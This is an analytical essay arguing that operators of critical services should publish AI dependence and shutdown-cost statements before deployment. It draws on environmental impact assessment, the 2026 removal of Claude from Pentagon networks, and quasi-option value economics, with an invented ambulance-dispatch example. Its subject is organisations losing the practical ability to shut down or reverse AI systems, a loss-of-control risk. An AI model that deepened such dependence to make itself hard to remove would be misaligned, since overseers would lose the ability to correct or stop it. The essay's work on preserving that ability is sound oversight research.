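# Requiring Statements of AI Dependence and Shutdown Cost Before Deployment: The Evidence from Environmental Impact Assessment

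## What is a dependence statement, and why require one before deployment?

A dependence statement is an account that the operator of a critical service would write and publish before an AI system goes live, describing how far the service will rely on the AI and what it would take to reverse that reliance. A service is critical if its interruption endangers life, security or the working of the economy, as with a power grid, a hospital, a payment network or an army. The two most important figures in the statement are the shutdown cost and the reversal cost. The shutdown cost is the losses from when the operator switches the AI off until the service is running again. The reversal cost is the shutdown cost plus the expense of rebuilding, recertifying and retraining for whatever replaces the AI.

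The proposal addresses the risk that an organisation will come to depend on an AI too heavily to shut it down without harm. The shutdown itself is often technically easy. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down systems in known data centres is relatively straightforward. But if a hospital has routed its emergency admissions through an AI for five years and no longer employs the people who used to do the work, it cannot turn the AI off without hurting patients. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general case, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but intervention grows harder because no workable alternative remains. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures all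 make interruption easier.

A model that quietly gets worse is a harder case than an outage, because the operator has to decide whether to turn it off. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of AI in regulated firms, worries more about this kind of failure. He imagines a lender whose credit-scoring model meets a new kind of customer. The model scores every application on time and every availability indicator looks normal, but its decisions become less and less accurate. Somebody then has to turn off a system that looks healthy, accepting a certain, immediate loss to avoid a harm that is still uncertain. If nobody has worked out the size of that loss, they will probably leave the system running.

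### How dependence forms

Dependence usually builds up without anyone deciding on it, and it tends to start with staff. The AI takes over the routine work, and the operator keeps some people on as a backup, then comes under pressure to cut them in a budget round. Shelby's example is a firm with an AI assistant for customer queries and a staffed contact centre that could take over if the assistant failed. He sees more danger in the temptation to shrink the contact centre below the size a backup needs than in the assistant failing. If the firm does shrink it that far, it loses its fallback, meaning the staff, equipment and procedures kept ready to run the service without the AI, even though the AI itself hasn't changed.

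Skills also fade among the people who stay. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues, without measurements, that firms which thin out their workforce may keep up their output but lose the capacity to recover, because experienced staff diagnose unfamiliar failures, remember why a system works as it does and train their successors. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a mathematical model in which skills return orders of magnitude more slowly than they disappeared, so that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. That estimate is a poor basis for planning because it comes from an equation and not from any observed workforce. It is more plausible that skills return more slowly than they are lost, since a team that takes years to train can be dismissed in weeks. The model also finds that a perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable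 in the long run, presumably because they never have a reason to practise.

Meanwhile, the organisation rebuilds its work around the AI. Forms, data formats, approval chains and other software come to depend on its outputs. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a German paper on AI and software, distinguishes several forms of lock-in. An organisation can tie its software to a platform, its infrastructure to a provider, or its software development to particular AI models. The last is the newest and probably the easiest to overlook. If the engineers who would build the replacement also rely on the AI for their work, removing it from the service does not end the dependence.

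Next, the alternatives to AI disappear. Shelby describes a firm that replaces a conventional rules engine with a machine-learning model to monitor payments. While the old engine still runs, the firm can switch back. Once the firm decommissions it, the firm has no way to monitor payments without AI. Model-risk reviews, which check whether the model is accurate and fair, would not reveal this.

Last, other services come to depend on the system. Electricity supports communications, which support logistics, finance and emergency response, so each new downstream user adds to the shutdown cost, often without the operator knowing. Shared suppliers make this worse. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes a thought experiment about a rule that lets a critical sector deploy any AI whose provider has satisfactory safety documents. Many operators pick the same compliant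 provider, and one fault then hits the whole sector at once, even though each approval was sound. The analysis concludes that even perfectly verified documentation does not create a fallback. It rates stricter paperwork as a weaker repair than spare capacity, a mix of providers, rollback plans and stress tests across the sector. This objection is serious, and it would apply to a statement that only described dependence.

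### What "reversal" can mean

People use "reversal" to mean at least three different things, and their costs may be very different. In a supplier switch, the operator replaces one AI model with another maker's. In a full reversal, the operator runs the service without AI, using people or conventional software. Sometimes neither is possible, and removing the AI means ending the service.

Shelby sorts AI dependencies in nearly the same way. He calls a dependency "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual process or a rules engine without more disruption than the firm can tolerate, and "irreducible" if the service cannot run without the AI.

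A dependence statement has to specify which kind of reversal its cost estimate covers, such as switching suppliers or going back to paper. An operator could honestly report a low reversal cost based on switching suppliers, but that figure would be useless if the system had to be removed because of a flaw shared by all models of its kind. In a dispute with one supplier, though, the cost of going back to paper is irrelevant.

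The operator also cannot determine the category from documents alone. Shelby holds that a fallback which exists on paper but has no resources behind it is not a control. Where the manual process has deteriorated, he calls the fallback "fictional" and the dependency irreducible, regardless of how the register lists it. To find out, the operator has to run a reversal test, a drill in which it switches the AI off and measures the time and the loss.

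### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for asking before deployment goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. He argued that society can control a technology early in its life but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". His main illustration, recounted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the car. Changing the design and use of cars was easy in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, but had become very hard by the time everyone could see it decades later. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which technologies grow to depend on each other, so that changing one means changing many. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025)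 applies the dilemma to AI in critical infrastructure, where operators may recognise the undesirable effects only after significant harm.

The way dependence forms, described in the previous pages, is a reason to ask for the statement early. Before deployment the fallback still exists, so the operator can count its staff and time its work. Any later estimate needs those numbers as a baseline, and they are hard to reconstruct once the team has dispersed. The operator can also still bargain with the supplier over data formats and exit terms, and whoever approves the project can still refuse it or ask for a version that is easier to undo.

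A subtler reason comes from Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that the literature on responsible innovation cites the dilemma constantly but engages much less with the rest of his work. He wanted decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought better forecasting was hopeless. He defined "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken, an idea closely related to reversal cost. He also maintained that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. If he was right, a dependence statement is far easier to write than a prediction of the harm an AI will do, because the operator needs to know only what removing the AI would involve, not why anyone might one day want it removed.

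Croy thinks this does not work. Staying correctable means paying for monitoring, for errors and for the time it takes to fix them. Those costs are hardest to measure early in a technology's life, when flexibility is cheapest to build in. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme to monitor smog if they could not foresee it. How much flexibility is worth buying also depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said we could not forecast.

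The objection is a strong one for AI. A hospital can state how many nurses its AI will replace this year, but not which other services will rely on the system in year eight. Uses spread, and a component that began in a minor role can become critical without anyone deciding that it should. The supplier may also change the model behind the interface without notice. Whoever writes the statement also wants the project to go ahead, and Collingridge himself complained that experts who work for large organisations and governments tend to be too optimistic about the technology they assess. Early estimates of dependence and shutdown cost will therefore be poor, and probably too low.

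Croy's own answer is that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, supports him with several decades of regulatory experience. Societies have controlled many new technologies well, mostly when the technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with emissions from combustion. They have done worse when the risk depends on how people and institutions respond, and when the capability is diffuse and ill-defined.

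An operator can estimate some parts of AI dependence, such as redundancies, expired contracts and incompatible data formats, because these are old problems. It is harder to predict how a whole economy will rearrange itself around a general-purpose technology. A reader might therefore reasonably trust a statement's figure for a shutdown in the first year but put little weight on its figure for the tenth.

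### Has any government required one?

The research literature reviewed here describes no dependence statement for AI that has been adopted or formally proposed. Shelby's comparison of British and European rules, which runs to July 2026, includes duties to map what a financial service depends on and to keep disruption within set limits, but no duty to publish, before installing an AI, the cost of removing it. This is weak evidence that no such requirement exists, since academic papers are a poor source of information on pending bills and agency drafts.

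Researchers have proposed several parts of a dependence statement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends inventories of AI dependencies and exercises in which operators run the service in a degraded state. Shelby wants each firm to keep a register of AI dependencies, sorted by the services they support. One of the safety constraints proposed in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is much stricter. Under it, a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears, the AI may not continue safety-relevant actions until the operator has restored the ability to stop it. A dependence statement is milder because it permits the dependency but requires the operator to state publicly what shutdown would cost.

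### The closest precedent

Dependence statements have no track record for AI, so the best available evidence comes from environmental impact assessment (EIA), the process of predicting and publishing a project's environmental effects before anyone approves it. EIA began with the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970. *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), calls NEPA the first federal statute to use the impact-statement approach. NEPA requires the responsible official to produce a detailed statement, now called an environmental impact statement (EIS), for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the action's effects, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives and any irreversible commitments of resources, the last of which is clearly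 relevant to AI dependence.

An agency first screens a proposed action by asking whether significant effects are likely (Department of Energy, 2015). It can exempt kinds of action that normally have no significant effects as "categorical exclusions," unless there are extraordinary circumstances. If the agency is unsure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, which leads either to a "finding of no significant impact" or to a full EIS.

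For a full EIS, the agency publishes a notice of intent and begins scoping, when it works out with the public which issues and alternatives to study. The alternatives make the document useful for a decision because they let a reader compare the proposed dam with a smaller dam or one somewhere else. The agency then publishes a draft. As EPA's *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process* described the rules in 2017, the public had at least 45 days to comment. The final statement had to answer the substantive comments, and the agency generally had to wait another 30 days before announcing its choice in a "record of decision".

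Parts of this classic procedure are now optional. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality finalized its repeal of the government-wide rules that had governed the process since 1978, which leaves each agency to its own procedures. Many of the new procedures make publishing a draft voluntary, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026) reports that the department's bureaus must publish the notice of intent but can otherwise choose whether to ask for public comment or circulate drafts for public review. Congress may go further. Johansson's *Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 62–33 on 19 November 2026 for a bill that would change project reviews and court challenges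 to permits, though it had not become law when he wrote five days later. Most of what is known about impact statements therefore concerns a fuller process than the one American agencies must follow today.

NEPA has always required an agency to study the effects of its action, but not to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court settled this in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), holding that agencies have no duty under the act to favour the environment in their decisions. NASA's *What is an Environmental Impact Statement?* similarly describes the analysis to the public as one of several factors in a decision that comes afterwards. An agency can predict serious damage, publish the prediction and go ahead. But if it skips the study or does it badly, a court may halt the project until the agency complies.

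A dependence statement modelled on the environmental impact statement would require disclosure but would not block deployment. A grid operator could report that removing its new AI would mean weeks of blackouts, and install it anyway. Whether such a duty is worth having depends on what mandatory disclosure does in practice, and five decades of impact statements allow four tests. The first is whether the statements changed decisions, by stopping projects or, perhaps more often, by altering them. The second is whether they filled up with boilerplate, standard text that fits any project and contains nothing that could prove wrong. The third is the effect of litigation, which can enforce an honest study but can also lead agencies to write for judges instead of readers. The fourth is whether the statements measured irreversibility credibly, which was a side issue for most dams and highways, one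 item on a list of five, but is the whole subject of a dependence statement.

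## What did it take to remove an AI model from the US military in 2026?

Impact statements provide evidence about what a disclosure duty does, but not about what it takes to remove an AI from a critical service. The best evidence on that comes from the US military, which removed the language model Claude from its classified networks in 2026. It began the removal while it was still using Claude in operations in Iran. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a full account, but officials, contractors and two courts have said enough to compare the early estimates with the outcome.

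The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but its maker, Anthropic, would not drop contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When negotiations failed in late February, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

### From the order to the last system

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Until shortly before the order, it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that Claude ran on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent and had no connection to weapons controls. Its best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir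 platform that militaries use for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Anthropic would continue serving the military for no more than six months. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks.

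Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. These agencies had probably used Claude mainly as a general assistant, which an office can lose without stopping work, although none seems to have measured the effect of losing it.

The lawsuits did not stop the military from removing Anthropic's model. On 26 March the California court suspended the orders but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. A separate designation under another statute stayed in force because the federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had led the talks with Anthropic,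 told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off the model and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, says that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because Claude was inside several systems. The delay from the end of August to 5 October was closer to five weeks. The removal took a little over seven months from the president's order.

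### What people predicted

The lowest estimate came from Scientific American, which reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes and quoted a source close to Palantir who called the swap "simple". Palantir hosted Claude for the military and sells Maven, so anyone on its side had a reason to reassure customers that the platform did not depend on one supplier. The estimate may well be right for installing the software, but the same article described the hardest part as rewiring everything people had built around the model. Any replacement for Claude also had to pass security reviews first. Kahn, who had no obvious commercial stake, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

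The highest estimate came from Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security and had helped the military bring in AI chatbots. In a March article republished by Air Force Times, Reuters quoted him as saying that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Saunders knew the process first-hand, but his business also gave him a reason to stress how hard such changes are. Another contractor, whom the article did not name, said only that recertification could take months.

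The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was also cautious. He said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Stanley was responsible for installing the replacements, so he had an interest in not promising too much. The six-month deadline was in effect a forecast too, but the officials who set it were also trying to put pressure on a supplier, and nothing in the court's account suggests that they based it on an inventory of systems.

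The deadline turned out to be the closest of these figures, but that does not show that Hegseth's office understood the systems better than Saunders did. A deadline from the defense secretary, unlike an outside estimate, changes how fast people work. Saunders was also describing the replacement of a whole system, whereas in much of this work the Pentagon seems to have changed only the model inside the system. Reviewers may also have hurried or let replacements run before all the paperwork was complete. Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked" but does not say which steps officials shortened.

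The estimates ranged from minutes to a year and a half, and much of the spread came from people timing different things. A removal time of "six months" in a dependence statement would be just as unclear unless the statement specified what would be finished by then. Six months could be the time until the new model was installed, until it was certified, or until the staff were working as well as before.

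### Where the cost fell

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published the cost of the removal. The sums in press reports and court papers measure other things. Anthropic's defence agreement was worth up to $200 million, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, but these are prices for services and give little indication of what it costs to change them. Anthropic told the California court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but a supplier's lost revenue would not normally count towards the operator's reversal cost.

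The available evidence lists only the components of removal, and most of it comes from the Reuters article. Contractors mentioned recertification first, since every replacement needs approval before it can run on a classified or military network. Maven also used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one source said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

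Pentagon developers had built AI agents to sift through large amounts of data, and moving to another supplier meant losing them. Replacing such agents is hard to budget for because their developers may be the only people who know they exist. This kind of dependence also grows after deployment, so a statement written in 2024 would have missed most of it.

Other staff went back to older methods. One official said that people were now querying some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, work Claude had done before. This manual work counts as shutdown cost, while recertifying and rebuilding are other parts of the reversal cost. The official called the change wasteful, but nobody reported how many hours the manual work took or whether the analysis got worse.

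Retraining operators is even less visible. Each model makes different kinds of mistakes, and operators who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. She expected the heaviest users to be most at risk because they had built the most customised workflows. If she was right, the switch caused some errors that nobody traced back to it.

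Some staff deliberately delayed the replacement, "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. The bet was not unreasonable, given that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Contractors also had to choose between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and unwinding Claude in a way that would let them return to it. The second option would protect them if the policy changed, but they would have to maintain two arrangements for longer.

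The legal question they were betting on is still open. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and upheld the separate designation by two votes to one (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Vincent reported later that month that 17 former national security officials supported the request. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) called a rehearing likely. If Anthropic wins, some offices may pay to switch back to its model.

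Accounts conflict on whether the military ended up with better or worse tools. In March a contractor said that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had a strong reason to present the change as a success, and the March complaints came from people who had just lost a tool they liked. Even a neutral party would find it hard to test the effect of the switch fairly, because all the models improved between March and September. Separating that effect from the general improvement would require measurements of the work from before February, and there is no sign that anyone took them.

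### Taking inventory after the order

Agencies and contractors mapped much of their reliance on Claude after the decision to remove it. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products and to begin winding down their use as part of the same effort. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that contained work done with Anthropic's help.

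This is the case's strongest support for dependence statements. An inventory made in 2024 or 2025 would have been incomplete, but before choosing a deadline, officials could have learned from it which systems needed a year and which needed a week.

It is less clear that a statement would have prevented the dependence. In September Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The department could have seen this earlier. It had signed up Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), yet seven months later it still had to clear and install alternatives for its classified work. A published statement might have pushed someone to act on the problem, or it might only have recorded what everyone involved already knew.

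### When did Claude leave Maven?

Maven was the most important system in the removal, but the date of Claude's removal from it is hard to establish. Michael said on 10 September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but he gave no date. 정 lists Maven among the systems that had contained Claude in a summary of the BBC report, but does not say which systems caused the delay.

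Reports from the summer narrow the range a little. In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If those tests included Maven, it must have moved in the summer, and "months ago" would have to mean two or three. On 26 October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was far from clear that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology. That doubt deserves limited weight because the articles it links to about the military's struggle to remove Claude date from March.

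What counts as removing a model is also unclear. An office can make ChatGPT the default in Maven in June and still have older workflows that use Claude in September. An official who counts users and an engineer who maintains those workflows would then disagree about whether the move is complete. Michael's "90%" figure is ambiguous in the same way, because he did not say whether he meant systems, users or queries. The remaining 10% may also have included the hardest cases.

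The end point is even harder to determine for code, because software written with Claude Code keeps running after the Pentagon loses access to Claude. The trade associations' complaint suggests that contractors did not know whether the ban covered such work. The ban's scope was also unclear for whole agencies. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April, during the phase-out. The October reports do not cover what happened to that use.

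If outsiders cannot establish when a reversal finished, even with months of press coverage and two lawsuits, they will find it harder to check a forecast of one. An operator can remedy this with fairly little effort by defining the removal date in advance as the date of the last query to the old model, and keeping the logs needed to prove it.

### A supplier switch, with rivals waiting

The Pentagon switched suppliers, which is the mildest form of reversal, and it did so in unusually good conditions. Three rival companies already had contracts. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, on 31 August.

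The old model also kept running while the new ones came in, so most of the shutdown cost never arose. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition and told reporters in early March that he did not want troops to lose important tools in the middle of major combat. An operator that had to turn off a dangerous model the same day would have no overlap between the old model and its replacements.

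The courts viewed the risk of a sudden shutdown differently. The majority in Washington took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The California court had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. If that is right, the military could keep running its copy even if Anthropic objected. Many civilian users of AI could not do the same, because they reach the model through the supplier's servers.

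The military's dependence on Claude was also recent and fairly shallow. It had used Claude for about two years, mostly to summarise and search information, and the analysts who went back to Excel still knew how to use it. That fallback might not have existed after ten years, or in a service that had dismissed those analysts.

For these reasons, the seven months are weak evidence about a full reversal, in which the military would have had to run Maven without any language model. The contracts with rivals would then have been useless as a fallback. A full reversal might have been quicker, since people returning to manual work do not have to wait for a new model to pass security reviews. But the losses would have lasted as long as the work stayed manual, and the only evidence of their size is one official's remark about spreadsheets.

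## How can the cost of reversal be put into numbers?

An operator who must estimate the cost of removing an AI system years in advance will know even less about that cost than the Pentagon did when it ordered Claude's removal. How precise the estimate must be depends on its use, which before deployment is mainly to decide whether to pay for a fallback. Economists developed a method for this kind of decision in 1974, though they were writing about wild land.

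### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or wait. It knows roughly what the dam would earn but not what the wild valley is worth, because botanists have yet to study its plants. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but once it floods the valley it cannot restore it. A conventional cost-benefit study would average the possible values of the wild valley and compare that average with the value of the dam.

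Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method favours the dam too much if the government will learn more before it has to choose again. They called the missing amount "quasi-option value", the extra value of keeping a choice open when one expects to learn more before choosing. Even a government that is indifferent to risk and cares only about average outcomes should count it. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

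Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a compact formula. If $B_{wild}$ and $B_{dam}$ are the later benefits of each use of the valley, and $E$ is the average weighted by probability, then

$$QOV = E[\max(B_{wild}, B_{dam})] - \max(E[B_{wild}], E[B_{dam}])$$

In the first term, the government learns what the valley is worth and then picks the better use. In the second, it chooses using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because a government that has learned the facts can still make the choice it would have made without them.

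Michael Hanemann later clarified, in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), that this number is a value of information, but only for someone who has kept the choice open. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) illustrates it with a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of western Mexico and might one day help breeders produce a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit, and calculated an option value of $328 million. On those assumptions, developing the land made sense only if the immediate gain over preservation exceeded that amount.

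Quasi-option value, the value of learning by waiting, is never negative, but the immediate benefits of going ahead can still outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make this point in *Quasi-Option Value* while correcting a critic.

### An invented example: AI dispatch

A hypothetical emergency-call service has decided to let an AI assign its ambulances. The numbers in this example are invented. They are in millions of dollars and include a price for harm to callers.

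The service gains 10 from the AI in the first period. In the second period, there is a 0.7 chance that the AI works well and the service gains another 60, and a 0.3 chance that the AI goes wrong and the service loses 80 if it keeps using it. The service can avoid that loss by going back to human dispatchers, which is a full reversal. Reversal costs 70 if the service has dismissed its dispatchers and 10 if it has kept a human fallback, but keeping the fallback also costs 10 over the two periods.

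First, suppose that nobody will find out in time whether the AI has gone wrong. The service then leaves the AI running, because the second period still brings an average gain of 18 (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 80). Dropping the fallback yields 28 in total, including the 10 from the first period, while keeping it yields 18 because the service pays for dispatchers it never uses.

If the service will find out in time but has no fallback, it reverses in the bad case, paying 70 to avoid losing 80, and the average result is 10 + 42 − 21 = 31. Keeping the dispatchers as a fallback is the better choice, because the average result is then 10 − 10 + 42 − 3 = 39.

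| | Drop the fallback | Keep the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The service cannot tell in time | 28 | 18 |
| The service can tell in time | 31 | 39 |
| It can tell in time, but puts the reversal cost without a fallback at 20 | 46 (truly 31) | 39 |

Learning is worth 21 to a service that has kept its fallback (39 − 18) but only 3 to one that has dropped it (31 − 28), because a service without dispatchers can do little with bad news. The quasi-option value of the fallback is the difference, 18. In the general form that Fisher and Hanemann gave in 1985, with $\hat V$ for the result if the service will learn and $V^*$ for the result if it won't,

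$$QOV = [\hat V(keep) - \hat V(drop)] - [V^*(keep) - V^*(drop)] = (39 - 31) - (18 - 28) = 18$$

The shorter formula for the valley would give 21 here. It assumes that information is useless after the irreversible step. That is true of a flooded valley but not quite of this case, where reversal is expensive but possible.

Most real services will have some chance of a timely warning, but no certainty of one. In this example, the fallback is worth keeping if the chance of finding out in time is better than five in nine, because 18 times that chance must exceed the fallback's cost of 10. Detection therefore matters nearly as much as the reversal cost. A lender whose credit model fails silently, as in Shelby's scenario, gets little from a fallback unless it also pays for monitoring. The dispatch service should pay at most 11 for monitoring that guarantees a timely warning, the difference between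 its best result with a warning (39) and without one (28).

Operators may learn about an AI mainly by using it, but the dispatch service can use the AI without dismissing its dispatchers, the step that is hard to undo. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development gets stronger if only development produces the information, as when a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. The service can find out whether the AI works while keeping its dispatchers, so this argument doesn't strengthen the case for dismissing them.

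The objection has more force against refusing to install the AI at all, but even then it matters how much the AI must be used before the service learns something. If the service can learn most of what it needs to know from a trial in one district, it has no reason to start with the whole city.

The example also oversimplifies by treating the choice as all or nothing. A real service could keep half its dispatchers, and Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when intermediate levels are possible. The service could also keep everyone for a year and then decide again. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, points out that a now-or-never comparison leaves out the value of being able to go ahead later, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A manager who compares dismissing the dispatchers today with employing them forever will therefore overestimate the cost of the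 fallback.

### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

Suppose the service's dependence statement lists the reversal cost without a fallback as 20 when it is actually 70. Dropping the fallback then appears to yield an average of 46, compared with 39 for keeping it, so the managers dismiss the dispatchers. The actual average is 31, which is 8 less than if they had kept the dispatchers.

The choice turns at a reversal cost of about 43. More generally, if the service will learn in time and would reverse in the bad case, the fallback is worth keeping when

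$$R > r + \frac{F}{p}$$

where $R$ is the reversal cost without a fallback, $r$ the reversal cost with one, $F$ the price of the fallback and $p$ the chance that the AI goes wrong. Here that is 10 + 10/0.3, or 43.3.

A dependence statement only has to show which side of the threshold the cost falls on, which is much easier than estimating it exactly. Estimates of 50 and 75 lead to the same decision, so nobody needs to argue over which is right. Above 80 the exact figure doesn't matter, because the service would keep a failing AI rather than reverse. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, similarly says that asking whether quasi-option value changes the decision is more useful than asking how large it is.

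The threshold also depends on the other inputs, though, and an operator who wants to drop the fallback can adjust those instead. If the chance of failure is 0.2, the threshold rises to 60. If the chance is below one in six, the fallback isn't worth its price even at the true reversal cost of 70. A statement with an accurate reversal cost could therefore still support a bad decision if the operator was too confident in the AI. Readers would also need to see the assumed chance of failure and the price of the fallback.

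The few attempts to estimate quasi-option value for real decisions also suggest putting effort into estimating conventional values. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the conventional values right, such as the forests' benefits to other countries.

### Why the inputs are hard to estimate

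The formula uses the reversal cost on the day the operator learns that something is wrong, which may be years after the statement was written. Suppose reversing the dispatch AI would cost 30 in its first year, when former dispatchers still live nearby and the old software still runs, and 70 by its fifth. A statement that reported only the first-year figure would be accurate, but it would put the cost below the threshold when the fifth-year cost would be above it. The Pentagon's AI agents added to its reversal cost in the same way. An operator could partly address this by giving a figure for each of several dates, with a wider range for the later ones.

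Each operator will also tend to assume that it is the only one reversing. A dispatch service might plan to hire back retired dispatchers, or to pass its calls to the next county until it has trained new ones. Both plans are sensible if only one service has a problem. If a flaw in a widely used model forces fifty services to switch it off in the same week, they will compete for the same retirees, and the next county will have no dispatchers to spare. Adding up the costs in the fifty statements would then understate the total, possibly by a lot, even if every statement was honest. No single operator can correct this, because it doesn't know what the others are counting on. Someone who reads all the statements could at least notice that several services have named the same backup.

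The cost of reversing with a fallback is uncertain too. The example assumes that the dispatchers are as good in the second period as they were when the AI arrived, but people who stop doing a job usually get worse at it.

### A model of skill loss

*The enrichment paradox* tries to predict how much worse. Its central equation tracks human capability $H$, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill), as people delegate a share $D$ of their tasks to AI:

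$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D$$

The first part represents learning, which comes only from tasks people still do themselves, hence the factor $(1-D)$. They learn faster when they already know something, but the small constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, means they can relearn slowly even from nothing. The second part represents forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the rates of learning and forgetting. In a companion equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person and when colleagues delegate too.

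In simulations of 100 workers, the workers' skill collapses once AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85, on a scale where 1 means parity with human experts. Workers keep more than 80% of full skill when AI capability is below 0.80, 59% at 0.85, and only 16% at 0.90. The threshold varies from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 as other settings change.

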